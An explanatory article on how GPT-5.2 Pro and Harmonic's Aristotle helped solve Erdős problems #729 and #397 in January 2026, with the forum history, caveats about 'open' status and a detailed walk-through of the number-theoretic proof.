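# Erdős problems #729 and #397: the GPT-5.2 Pro solutions of January 2026

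## The problems, the tools and the sequence of events

Around the weekend of 10–11 January 2026, people using AI systems solved two problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Erdős problem #729 is about factorials, and #397 is about products of central binomial coefficients. Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and the forum user Leeham solved #729. Neel Somani, a software engineer, solved #397. The proofs came from GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that OpenAI offered through ChatGPT. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, rewrote them in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Days earlier, Barreto had used the same two tools to solve the closely related #728. Somani's solution of #397 was later found not to be the first, because a nearly identical problem had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

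### Erdős, Bloom's website and the word "open"

Erdős wrote over 1,500 papers and posed unsolved questions in many of them and in his letters, often offering his own money as a prize. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect these questions because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. He meant the list for himself and put it on a website mainly so he could reach it from anywhere, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In August 2025 he added comment threads, where a community of professionals and hobbyists formed. Many of the events described below took place in those threads.

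The site listed 1,179 problems in January 2026, 483 of them solved, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team led by Google DeepMind. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems reports that the list had grown to 1,221 problems by 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved.

Most of the rest are labelled "open", which on this site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Feng and colleagues took this definition from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies by scientists who had tried out that model. In a disclaimer on open problems, Bloom writes that the status reflects his own current belief and that there may be literature he does not know. In the site's FAQ, he also tells visitors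 not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is in fact unsolved.

The label also doesn't show how hard anyone has tried to solve a problem, even one that has been listed for fifty years. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has kept a public record of AI work on these problems, has pointed out that many of the easier ones never received serious study, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports.

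By January 2026, these warnings had proved justified. In October 2025 OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems on the site whose solutions were already in print. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to #333 that he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem no human had solved. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper, co-written by Erdős, that resolved it. Barreto conceded the mistake and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature. Of the 13 "open" problems for which Feng and colleagues on the DeepMind team report a meaningful correct answer, 8 turned out to have a solution in the literature.

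Bloom often rewords problems on the site because he finds Erdős's version unclear or too long, and sometimes he has to decide what Erdős meant. When the original is vague, people can disagree about whether a proof answers it, as happened with #728.

### From prompt to checked proof

Barreto and his friend Liam Price, who had met on a Discord server about AI, began entering Erdős problems into ChatGPT in late 2025. At first they used the free version and picked open problems at random, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. An AI researcher later gave each of them a subscription to the Pro version. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problem look easier than it was, which Barreto called "gaslighting". Price would also paste the model's solution into a new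 chat, ask the model to check it, and repeat this until the solution looked workable.

At this stage, GPT-5.2 Pro produces an informal proof, written in prose and formulas like a proof in a mathematics paper. Such a proof can contain errors that are hard to see. A bound may fail for small cases, or a step introduced with "clearly" may be false. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the models' output.

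Aristotle then tries to formalise the informal argument, that is, to write the same theorem and proof in Lean. It has to fill in the steps that the informal proof skips, because a Lean proof must include them. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for #728 contained some minor errors, which Aristotle corrected on its own.

Lean is an open-source proof assistant that began at Microsoft Research in 2013, as Dataconomy notes. It checks proofs but does no creative work. Every line of a Lean proof must follow from earlier lines, from the axioms or from theorems already in a library, or the file fails to compile. Once a file compiles, the main remaining doubt is whether the theorem stated at the top is the one Erdős had in mind, which Lean cannot check.

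A Lean file is hard for people to read, so Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the most active people on the forum, worked with ChatGPT to turn the formal proof of #728 back into prose. ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the words. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) reports that he then checked everything by hand, to the standard he would want for his own journal submission. His appendix on "the story of this proof" is the most careful chronology of that week.

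### What happened between 4 and 11 January

On 4 January Barreto announced a Lean proof for #728, which Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Erdős had asked how far a + b can exceed n when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, but the wording on the site allowed more than one reading. The forum's participants agreed that the result was partial, because Barreto had proved one version of the problem and they thought Erdős had meant another.

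On 5 January Barreto went back to GPT-5.2 Pro and asked whether the argument could be upgraded to the version that the forum had settled on. The response was that it could, and Aristotle used this response to produce a formal proof on 6 January. The same day, Boris Alexeev, another participant, ran Aristotle on its own output and got a simpler proof, which Sothanaphan put into prose.

For a while some people on the forum thought that the upgraded proof rested on a mathematical observation by a human, which would have undone the claim that the AI systems had worked autonomously. Barreto explained that he had supplied no such observation, and Tao vouched for the result. The user KoishiChan, who had a record of finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly been first to solve, looked for one here and found nothing. (Journalists tend to give a single date for #728. Quanta Magazine,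 which credits Barreto and Price together, has the solution in hand by 4 January. That is the date of the first proof, and the forum accepted only the second as a full answer.)

The solution to #729 came on 10 January. *Problem #729*, a copy of the problem's page from Bloom's site, credits Barreto and Leeham, "using ChatGPT and Aristotle", and describes the proof as a modification of the one for #728. The solution to #401, a similar question that Erdős posed later, followed on 11 January. Feng and colleagues, who include Barreto, attribute that solution to GPT-5.2 Pro as well and name Barreto as partly responsible.

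The date of the #397 solution is known less exactly. In *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, Harvey (2026) wrote on Monday 12 January that Somani had put the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro "this weekend", which means the 10th or the 11th. Somani, a former quantitative researcher who had founded a startup, was testing the new model at the time. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, he pasted the problem into ChatGPT, left it to think for 15 minutes and returned to a full solution. He then went through the proof himself and had Harmonic's system formalise it. He said he wanted to find a baseline for when language models can solve open problems and when they struggle.

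Only #728 dates from the first week of January, though all of these results are often dated to that week. #729 and #397 date from the following weekend, about six or seven days after Barreto's first announcement, so they fall in "the same week" as #728 only if that means any period of about seven days.

### The arithmetic that the proofs use

Both problems reduce to counting how many times a given prime divides a given factorial. The tools for this are old and elementary, and small numbers are enough to show how they work.

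The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! = 24 and 6! = 720. A vertical bar stands for "divides": 4! | 6!, because 720 = 24 × 30. The binomial coefficient C(n, k) = n!/(k! (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. When n is even and k is exactly half of it, the result is a central binomial coefficient,

C(2m, m) = (2m)!/(m!)²,

or C_m for short. The first five are 2, 6, 20, 70 and 252. Each comes from the one before it by a simple factor, since almost everything cancels in the quotient:

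C_m / C_{m−1} = 2(2m − 1)/m.

For m = 5 the formula gives 18/5, which equals 252/70. The solution of #397 uses the formula several times and very little else.

The p-adic valuation ν_p(x) is the exponent of the prime p in the factorisation of x. For example, 720 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5, so ν_2(720) = 4, ν_3(720) = 2, ν_5(720) = 1 and ν_7(720) = 0. Multiplying numbers adds their valuations, and dividing subtracts them. So x divides y exactly when ν_p(x) ≤ ν_p(y) for every prime p. This means we can prove divisibility one prime at a time.

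A negative valuation means that the prime remains in the denominator when the fraction is reduced. For 6!/(4! 4!), the valuation is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 at the prime 2, 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 at 3, and 1 at 5, so the fraction, 720/576, equals 5/4. Thus 4! 4! does not divide 6!, but only because of the prime 2. Problem #729 is about failures of this kind, where only small primes prevent divisibility.

Legendre's formula gives the valuation of a factorial without any need to compute the factorial:

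ν_p(n!) = ⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ + …

Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The first term counts the multiples of p up to n, each of which contributes one factor of p. The second term counts the multiples of p², each of which contributes a second factor, and so on. Once the power of p exceeds n, all further terms are zero. For 10! and p = 2, the sum is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8.

For the prime 2 there is a neater version:

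ν_2(n!) = n − (the number of 1s in binary n).

In binary, 10 is 1010, which has two 1s, so the exponent of 2 in 10! is again 10 − 2 = 8. This works because n is a sum of distinct powers of 2, here 8 + 2. Halving 8 repeatedly gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, one less than 8, and halving 2 gives 1, one less than 2. Each 1 in the binary expansion therefore lowers the total by one. For a general prime p, the same reasoning gives ν_p(n!) = (n − s_p(n))/(p − 1), where s_p(n) is the sum of the digits of n in base p.

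The subtracted amount is tiny compared with n. One million has 20 binary digits, only seven of which are 1s, so 2 divides 1,000,000! exactly 999,993 times. A quantity is O(log n) if, for all large n, its size is at most log n times a constant that does not depend on n. (Here log is the natural logarithm, but a different base would change only the constant.) A number n has at most log₂ n + 1 binary digits, so it has at most that many 1s, and therefore ν_2(n!) = n + O(log n). The formula has a plus sign even though the amount is subtracted, because an O-term may be negative.

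Kummer's theorem does for binomial coefficients what Legendre's formula does for factorials. In the case that matters here, ν_p(C(2m, m)) equals the number of carries when one adds m + m in base p. A carry is the 1 that passes to the next column when a column's total reaches p. With m = 5, the additions for the first four primes look like this:

| Prime p | 5 in base p | 5 + 5 in base p | Carries |
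|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 1010 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 101 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 13 | 1 |

For primes p ≥ 11, 5 + 5 fits into a single base-p digit, so nothing carries. The theorem thus gives the whole factorisation, C(10, 5) = 2² × 3² × 7 = 252, from a few simple additions.

The theorem follows from Legendre's formula in its digit-sum form. Put that formula into (2m)!/(m!)² and the terms in m cancel, which leaves

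ν_p(C(2m, m)) = (2s_p(m) − s_p(2m))/(p − 1).

Now compare the digits before and after the addition. If nothing carries, the digit sum of 2m is exactly twice that of m. Each carry removes p from one column and puts 1 into the next, so it lowers the digit sum by p − 1. Dividing the total loss by p − 1 therefore counts the carries. (Aristotle did not have to prove any of this for #728. Kummer's theorem was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the formal proof simply calls it.)

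Kummer's theorem is useful because it turns a question about enormous numbers into one about digits. A digit of at least p/2 always produces a carry when doubled, regardless of the other columns. In base 3, for example, 26 is 222, so 26 + 26 carries three times and 27 divides C(52, 26). But 13 is 111 in base 3, and doubling it gives 222 without a carry, so C(26, 13) = 10,400,600 is not a multiple of 3. One way to find a central binomial coefficient C(2m, m) with many factors of p is therefore to look for an m with many large digits in base p.

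## What problem #729 asks and how it differs from #728

Problem #729 concerns the fraction n!/(a! b!) in lowest terms, for positive integers a, b and n. Fix a constant C > 0. The question is whether infinitely many triples (a, b, n) satisfy

a + b > n + C log n

while every prime in the fraction's denominator stays below a limit that depends on C alone. The limit may be enormous, but it has to stay where it is while n grows. The quantity k = a + b − n is the gap, so the first condition says that the gap exceeds C log n.

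If the fraction must be a whole number, with no exception for small primes, the answer is no for every large C. Erdős proved this in 1968 in *Aufgabe 557* ("Problem 557"), published in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*.

### Erdős's bound, from powers of 2 alone

The theorem is that if a! b! divides n!, then a + b ≤ n + O(log n). The proof needs only the prime 2.

Suppose a! b! divides n!. Then a! b! contains at most as many factors of 2 as n! does. By Legendre's formula, with s₂ counting the 1s in binary,

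(a − s₂(a)) + (b − s₂(b)) ≤ n − s₂(n),

which rearranges to

a + b − n ≤ s₂(a) + s₂(b) − s₂(n).

Neither a nor b can exceed n, because a! and b! each divide n!. So each has at most log₂ n + 1 binary digits and at most that many 1s, while n has at least one 1. The gap is therefore at most 2 log₂ n + 1. For n = 1,000,000, the gap is at most 40.

For 10! = 7! · 6!, the two sides of the inequality are equal. The gap is 7 + 6 − 10 = 3. In binary, 7 is 111, 6 is 110 and 10 is 1010, so the right-hand side is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. The sides are equal because 10! and 7! · 6! have the same number of factors of 2.

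The bound has the right order of magnitude, since Erdős already knew that, for some c > 0, gaps of c log n occur for infinitely many n. Pomerance's *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* shows that, for almost all m, m! (m + k)! divides (2m)! for k as large as 0.7 log m. Here "almost all" means that the share of exceptions among the numbers up to x tends to zero. Li's *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400* (2026) comes close to the best constant by showing that, for any fixed c below 3/log 12 ≈ 1.207, almost all n have some a and b with a! b! dividing n! and a gap of at least c log n. It also improves the upper bound of 2 log₂ n above to log₂ n plus a term of size log log n, which makes the coefficient of log n equal to 1/log 2 ≈ 1.443.

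These constants show which part of #729 is nontrivial. For C below 1.207, the answer is trivially yes, because the fraction can be an integer, with no primes in its denominator. For C above 1.443, the fraction cannot be an integer once n is large, so some prime must appear in its denominator.

### What changes without the small primes

Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975) raised the question near the end of *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*. After recalling the 1968 bound, they wrote, "It is possible that this is due only to the small primes." The suspicion is natural, since the proof of the bound uses only the prime 2.

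To see what the other primes do, run the same calculation for a general prime p. Legendre's formula in its digit-sum form shows that p stays out of the denominator exactly when

a + b − n ≤ s_p(a) + s_p(b) − s_p(n).

A base-p digit can contribute as much as p − 1 to a digit sum, compared with at most 1 for a binary digit, so larger primes leave room for a larger gap. Li's sharper argument, with p in place of 2, limits the gap to roughly (p − 1)/log p times log n. The coefficient is 1.44 for p = 2, 1.82 for 3, 2.49 for 5, 3.08 for 7 and about 21.7 for 101.

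So if C = 3, the primes 2, 3 and 5 must all appear in the denominator once n is large. A larger C forces more primes into the denominator, so the limit in #729 has to depend on C. This doesn't show that such triples exist. A triple needs a and b that satisfy the inequality for every prime above the limit at once, and the inequality for each prime p depends on the base-p digits of a, b and n. Barreto and Leeham's proof gives infinitely many such triples for every C.

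Their "affirmative" answer is easy to misread because the copy of Bloom's page in *Problem #729* gives both a formal question and a paraphrase, and the two have opposite answers. "Affirmative" refers to the formal question. The paraphrase asks whether a! b! | n!, "ignoring what happens on small primes", still implies Erdős's bound a + b ≤ n + O(log n), and the answer to that is no.

If one ignores only the primes up to 100, the prime 101 still limits the gap to about 21.7 log n, so a logarithmic bound survives with a worse constant. But no single constant works for every list of ignored primes, because for any C, a long enough list allows gaps above C log n infinitely often.

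### Problem #728 and its extra factorial

Erdős and colleagues next ask the question that became #728. Can a! b! divide n! (a + b − n)! when a and b are both larger than εn, for a small fixed ε > 0, and a + b again exceeds n + C log n?

In terms of the gap, the condition is a! b! | n! k!. The extra k! on the right makes a great difference. For each prime p it adds ν_p(k!), which is (k − s_p(k))/(p − 1), and this nearly cancels the k that caused the trouble before. The condition at p becomes

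s_p(k) ≤ s_p(a) + s_p(b) − s_p(n),

so the gap itself no longer has to fit under a sum of digits. Only its digit sum does. At the prime 2, s₂(k) is at most log₂ k + 1, which is tiny when k is itself about log n. Erdős's argument then gives no logarithmic bound, and indeed none holds: Pomerance obtains the divisibility for gaps up to exp(0.8 √(log m)), with n = 2m, and this eventually outgrows every multiple of log n.

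There is an equivalent form without factorials. With N = a + b, the condition in #728 says that C(N, k) divides C(N, a).

A solution of #728 does not necessarily solve #729. If a! b! divides n! k!, then the denominator of n!/(a! b!) divides k!, so it contains no prime above k. But k grows with n, and #729 requires a fixed limit on the primes. The reverse implication also fails, because #729 allows small primes in the denominator to any power, while in #728 the factor k! has to cancel them completely. The earlier example 6!/(4! 4!) = 5/4 has a gap of 2, and multiplying it by 2! gives 5/2, which is not an integer.

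### What the question in #728 was supposed to be

The 1975 wording sets a lower limit on a and b but no upper limit, which allows trivial solutions. *Problem #728*, primereboot's copy of Bloom's page, lists several.

The team behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, found a family of examples with very large a and b. For any w at least as large as both C log n and εn, the family has a = n + w + 1 and b = (n + w + 1)!/n! − 1. Then a! b! equals n! (b + 1)!, which divides n! (a + b − n)! because the latter equals n! (b + 1 + w)!. For example, n = 2 and w = 1 give a = 4 and b = 11, and 4! · 11! divides 2! · 13! with quotient 13.

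Requiring a, b ≤ n removes this family but leaves the simplest solution, a = b = n, for which the gap is n and the condition becomes n! n! | n! n!. It also leaves solutions where b = n − 1 and a is a large divisor of n, for which the quotient is n/a.

Neither of these works for #729. With a = b = n, the fraction is n!/(n! n!) = 1/n!, whose denominator contains every prime up to n. With b = n − 1, it is n/a!, and since a is at least εn, the denominator still contains primes that grow with n. Both choices work in #728 only because of the extra factorial. Since #729 rules them out, it is the better-posed question as stated, even though it has fewer conditions.

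For #728, Bloom concludes on his page that Erdős and his co-authors no doubt had in mind a condition such as a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n, which keeps both numbers a fixed proportion below n. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a statement of the problem in Lean, instead requires the gap k = a + b − n to lie between C log n and C′ log n, for constants C < C′. The two conditions have almost the same effect when the gap is small. If b > εn and k < C′ log n, then a = n + k − b < (1 − ε)n + C′ log n, so here too a is kept away from n.

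The theorem in Sothanaphan's account of the proof satisfies both versions. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, it gives infinitely many triples with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. In the construction, b is n/2 and a is n/2 plus the gap. Bloom's page says that the result appears to answer the question "in the spirit it was intended". A much stronger claim isn't possible, because the original wording has trivial solutions.

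### One triple for both problems

For example, when n = 16, a = 12 and b = 8, the gap is 12 + 8 − 16 = 4. This triple has the same shape as the construction just described, since b = n/2 and a = n/2 + 4. It is also far from the trivial solutions, because a is only three quarters of n.

For #728 the relevant quotient is

16! · 4!/(12! · 8!) = 26,

an integer. In the binomial form, C(20, 4) = 4,845 divides C(20, 12) = 125,970, and the quotient is again 26. For #729, which has no 4! in the numerator, it is

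16!/(12! · 8!) = 13/12,

and the denominator, 12 = 2² × 3, contains only the primes 2 and 3. The exponents show how the factor 4! turns the second quotient into the first:

| Prime | Exponent in 16!/(12! · 8!) | Exponent in 4! | Exponent in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The −2 in the first row means that Erdős's inequality fails there. In binary, 12 has two 1s, while 8 and 16 have one each, so the digit sums allow a gap of at most 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The actual gap is 4, so two factors of 2 remain in the denominator.

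One triple illustrates the two statements but proves nothing about infinitely many triples. It shows especially little about #729, because for any single fraction one can set the limit above every prime in the denominator. The problem becomes difficult only when the same limit must work for infinitely many n.

### Problem #401, and why "infinitely many" matters

In a 1980 monograph, Erdős and Ronald Graham came back to the question in a form that says exactly which primes one may ignore. Let p_r be the r-th prime. Problem #401 asks for a function f(r) that tends to infinity with r and has the following property: for infinitely many n there are a₁ and a₂ with

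a₁ + a₂ > n + f(r) log n

such that a₁! a₂! divides n! · 2ⁿ · 3ⁿ ⋯ p_rⁿ.

The added powers supply up to n extra factors of each of the first r primes and none of any other prime. In #729 one picks C first and then looks for a limit on the primes. Here one fixes the primes first, and f(r) is how large a multiple of log n the gap can then reach. According to primereboot's *Problem #401*, this is arguably a more precise statement of #729. The triple above fits the case r = 2, since 12! · 8! divides 16! · 2² · 3, which uses only two of the sixteen extra 2s allowed and one of the sixteen extra 3s.

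Erdős and Graham did not make clear whether they wanted such a₁ and a₂ for infinitely many n or for all large n. Sothanaphan, using ChatGPT, found that the second version is false. Let q = p_{r+1} be the first prime not on the list. For every n of the form q^j − 1, the divisibility forces a₁ + a₂ ≤ n + 2q, so the gap a₁ + a₂ − n is at most 2q, while log n goes to infinity.

A short argument with carries shows why. Write a and b for a₁ and a₂, and use the identity

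n!/(a! b!) = C(a + b, a)/((n + 1)(n + 2) ⋯ (a + b)).

The first factor in the denominator is n + 1 = q^j, which contains q exactly j times. By the general form of Kummer's theorem, the exponent of q in C(a + b, a) is the number of carries when a and b are added in base q. Both a and b have at most j digits in base q, because if either were q^j or more, its factorial would contain more factors of q than n! does. So there are at most j carries, and the factor n + 1 accounts for all of them. No later factor can be a multiple of q, so the product must stop before the next multiple, n + 1 + q. Hence a + b ≤ n + q, which is slightly better than the stated bound.

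The restriction can loosen sharply from one n to the next. If we ignore the primes 2 and 3, then q = 5. At n = 24 the prime 5 allows a gap of at most 4, but at n = 25 it allows a gap of 13, for instance with a = 24 and b = 14.

The same numbers also settle a variant of #729. In the 1975 paper, the words "infinitely many n" are followed by a bracketed query about all sufficiently large n. The answer to that query is no. For any proposed limit on the primes, take a prime q above the limit and let n = q^j − 1. If q does not divide the denominator, the gap is at most q, which is less than C log n once j is large enough. Barreto and Leeham's positive answers to #401 and #729 are for the version with infinitely many n.

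## How the proof of #729 works

The proof of #729 reuses the triples from the proof of #728. For each prime p, it compares the number of carries in adding a number m to itself in base p with the number of factors of p in a binomial coefficient built from the numbers just above m. Problem #728 requires only that there be at least as many carries as factors. For almost every m, there are far more carries than factors at the small primes, and the proof of #729 uses this excess. The steps below follow Sothanaphan's write-up and the general theorem in its appendix, which also covers #729 and #401.

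### A family of triples with one free number

Fix a constant c > 0 and a large number M, and let k be c log M rounded down. For a whole number m between M and 2M, take the triple

n = 2m, b = m, a = m + k.

The gap a + b − n is then k. Since n lies between 2M and 4M, log n exceeds log M by less than 1.4. So if c is slightly larger than the constant C in #729, the gap is greater than C log n for all large M, which leaves only the choice of m.

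For this triple, #728 requires (m + k)! m! to divide (2m)! k!. If one writes the binomial coefficients out as factorials and cancels, the quotient becomes

(2m)! k!/((m + k)! m!) = C(2m, m)/C(m + k, k),

so the condition is that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). In #729 there is no k! in the numerator, and the fraction is

(2m)!/((m + k)! m!) = C(2m, m)/(C(m + k, k) · k!).

The surplus at a prime p is ν_p(C(2m, m)) − ν_p(C(m + k, k)). The triple satisfies the condition in Problem #728 when the surplus is at least 0 at every prime. For Problem #729, the surplus must be at least ν_p(k!), but only at primes above a fixed limit.

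Some choices of m fail even the easier test. For example, when m = 13 and k = 2, C(15, 2) = 105 = 3 × 5 × 7, but C(26, 13) is not a multiple of 3, as shown earlier, so the surplus at 3 is −1. The proof has to find values of m for which no prime has a negative surplus.

### Why one number above m is enough to watch

The binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) is the product (m + 1)(m + 2)⋯(m + k) divided by k!. Let V be the exponent of the highest power of p that divides any single factor of that product. The claim is that

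ν_p(C(m + k, k)) ≤ V.

Pomerance proves it by setting aside one factor m + i that is divisible by p^V and counting the factors of p in the rest. For each j up to V, k consecutive numbers include at most k/p^j multiples of p^j, rounded up. One of these is the number set aside, so at most k/p^j, rounded down, remain. By Legendre's formula, adding these up over j gives at most ν_p(k!). Dividing by k! therefore cancels all the factors of p in the other numbers, leaving at most V.

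With m = 8 and k = 4, for example, the numbers from m + 1 to m + k are 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their product has three factors of 3, two from 9 and one from 12. Dividing by 4! removes one, so C(12, 4) = 495 has two, as many as 9 has.

This step matters because the whole product contains roughly k/(p − 1) factors of p, while V is usually close to log k/log p. For k = 1,000, the product contains about 1,000 factors of 2, while V at p = 2 is usually about 10. By Kummer's theorem, ν_p(C(2m, m)) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p, so for #728 it is enough to find an m that produces at least V carries at every prime.

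### Primes above 2k

If p > 2k, every m produces enough carries. Suppose p^J divides m + i, where i is between 1 and k and J ≥ 1. Then m leaves remainder p^J − i when divided by p^J, so the last J base-p digits of m are the digits of p^J − i. The final digit is p − i, and the J − 1 digits before it all equal p − 1. Since i ≤ k < p/2, each of these J digits is greater than p/2 and carries when doubled. Doubling m therefore produces at least J carries.

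For example, let m = 119, k = 5 and p = 11. Then m + 2 = 121 = 11², and 119 has the base-11 digits 10 and 9. Both digits carry when 119 is doubled, so 121 divides C(238, 119).

### Primes up to 2k

For smaller primes, the digit p − i may be less than p/2, and then it may not produce a carry. The case m = 13 failed for this reason, since 13 + 2 = 15 is a multiple of 3 but the last base-3 digit of 13 is only 1. The proof counts how many values of m can fail. A value of m can fail for a given prime p because it has too few large base-p digits, or because one of the numbers m + i is divisible by an unusually high power of p.

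A base-p digit is called large if it is at least p/2. A random digit is large with probability θ, where θ = 1/2 for p = 2 and θ = (p − 1)/(2p) for odd p. The lowest value of θ is 1/3, at p = 3, where only the digit 2 is large. Let L be the greatest whole number with p^L ≤ M^0.9. The expected number of large digits among the last L digits of a random m is μ = Lθ, and the proof requires at least half that many, μ/2.

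The Chernoff bound limits the chance that a sum of independent random quantities falls far below its average. Here it gives

probability of at most μ/2 large digits ≤ e^(−μ/8).

The numbers from M to 2M don't fill every remainder modulo p^L equally often, but no remainder occurs more than (M + 1)/p^L + 2 times. So at most

(M + 1)e^(−μ/8) + 2p^L

values of m have too few large digits. The second term is at most 2M^0.9, which is negligible compared with M. This is why the proof looks only at the last 90 per cent or so of the digits: with all of them, p^L would be about as large as M and the error term could swamp the count.

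For the high powers, let J now be the greatest exponent with p^J ≤ k. Any k consecutive numbers include a multiple of p^J, so V is at least J. The proof allows V to exceed this a little, as long as V < J + t, where t is 10 log log M rounded up. If V is J + t or more, then p^(J+t) divides some m + i, which fixes the remainder of m modulo p^(J+t). There are k possible values of i, so the number of bad m is at most

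k((M + 1)/p^(J+t) + 2) ≤ (M + 1)p^(1−t) + 2k.

The remaining step is to show that a single m can avoid both failures at all primes up to 2k. The union bound is enough for this: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. This holds even when the events aren't independent, so the proof doesn't depend on how the digits of m in base 2 relate to its digits in base 3 or base 5.

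There are fewer than 2k primes to consider, and k is about c log M. Since log p is at most about log log M, μ is at least about 0.3 log M/log log M, so e^(−μ/8) shrinks faster than any fixed power of log M. The high powers contribute at most about 2k · 2^(1−t), which is of order (log M)^(−5.9). Both sums tend to zero, so for large M, almost every m between M and 2M has enough large digits and no unusually high power at any of these primes. The argument proves that such m exist but does not construct one.

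For example, if c = 1 and M = 10^2000, then k = 4,605. The largest prime up to 2k is 9,209, which is the most difficult case because a number has fewer digits in a larger base. Here L = 454 and μ is about 227. The proof requires at least 114 large digits, and the Chernoff bound puts the chance of failure below 5 × 10^(−13). Even if every prime up to 2k were this difficult, fewer than one m in a billion would have too few large digits for any of them. The other requirement is V < 85 at p = 9,209, and across all the primes the chance of an unusually high power is below 10^(−25). So nearly every m of this size has at least 114 carries at 9,209, and 84 would be enough.

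The same estimates fail when M = 10^1000, because at the largest prime they guarantee only about 61 carries but allow V to reach 77. Much smaller triples, such as (16, 12, 8), can still satisfy #728, but this proof doesn't cover them.

### How large the surplus is

For the values of m that pass both tests, the number of carries is at least μ/2, which is about 0.15 log M/log p or more. V is smaller than J + t, which is only of order log log M. Subtracting V therefore makes almost no difference when M is large, and

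surplus ≥ c₂ log m/log p for every prime p ≤ 2k,

where c₂ can be any constant below 0.15.

Sothanaphan's general theorem, Theorem 2 in the write-up, extends this to a much larger range of k. There are constants c₁, c₂ > 0, independent of m, k and p, such that for almost all m and every k up to exp(c₁√(log m)), the surplus is at least c₂ log m/log p at each prime p ≤ 2k and at least 0 at each larger prime.

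The proof is the same except for the allowance t. With k as large as exp(c₁√(log M)), the union bound runs over many more primes, so unusually high powers of p must be much rarer. Taking t of order √(log M) ensures this. The carries still outnumber V if c₁ is small, because log p is at most about c₁√(log M), so log M/log p is at least about √(log M)/c₁.

The result for #728 follows immediately, since that problem requires only a surplus of at least 0. The argument also gives a far larger gap than the logarithmic one that #728 required. Tao had pointed out on the forum that the argument could give a gap this large.

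Sothanaphan proves that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for almost all m when k is at most exp(c√(log m)), for any c below √(log 2) ≈ 0.833. He considers this limit plausible but does not prove that it is the true one. There is a heuristic reason why the range may not extend much further. For a prime p close to k, m has about log m/log k digits in base p, and the chance that none of them carries is about 2^(−log m/log k). There are roughly k/log k primes of that size. Once log k is greater than √(log 2 · log m), a growing number of these primes should have no carries, and any such prime can prevent the divisibility.

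The constant 0.15 could also be higher. It is low partly because the argument ignores the middle digit (p − 1)/2 of an odd base p, which produces a carry exactly when one arrives from the column to its right. In base 3, for example, a 1 doubles to 2, and an incoming carry raises this to 3. Sothanaphan therefore models the carries from column to column as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. In base 3, the chance of a carry is 2/3 after a carry and 1/3 otherwise. For every prime base, half the columns carry in the long run.

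If one also raises the threshold from half the average to just below the average, and uses nearly all of the digits, c₂ can be any number below 1/2 when k is of order log m. ChatGPT drafted this refinement, and Sothanaphan edited and checked it.

### What changes when k! is missing

The exponent of p in the fraction for #729 is the surplus minus ν_p(k!). At primes above 2k, ν_p(k!) is 0 and the surplus is at least 0, so these primes stay out of the denominator. For p ≤ 2k, Legendre's formula gives

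ν_p(k!) ≤ k/(p − 1) ≤ c log m/(p − 1).

The surplus is at least c₂ log m/log p. It covers ν_p(k!) whenever

c₂ log m/log p ≥ c log m/(p − 1), that is, (p − 1)/log p ≥ c/c₂.

The factor log m has cancelled, and (p − 1)/log p grows without bound as p increases, so the inequality holds for every prime above a threshold that depends only on c. That threshold stays fixed as m, and with it n, goes to infinity. This gives infinitely many triples whose denominators contain only primes below one limit, which is what #729 asks for.

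The example with M = 10^2000 and k = 4,605 shows where the threshold comes from. In the table, the carries are approximate averages for m of this size:

| Prime p | Carries in m + m | ν_p(4605!) | In the denominator for a typical m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 3,320 | 4,596 | yes |
| 3 | about 2,100 | 2,298 | yes |
| 5 | about 1,430 | 1,149 | no |
| 7 | about 1,180 | 764 | no |
| 101 | about 500 | 45 | no |

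The surplus is the number of carries minus ν_p(C(m + k, k)), but here the subtracted term is typically about a dozen at most and changes none of the answers. As p increases, the number of carries falls roughly like 1/log p, while ν_p(k!) falls roughly like 1/p, so the number of carries exceeds ν_p(k!) from some prime onwards. With a larger c, ν_p(k!) grows in proportion to c but the number of carries does not, so the crossover moves to a larger prime.

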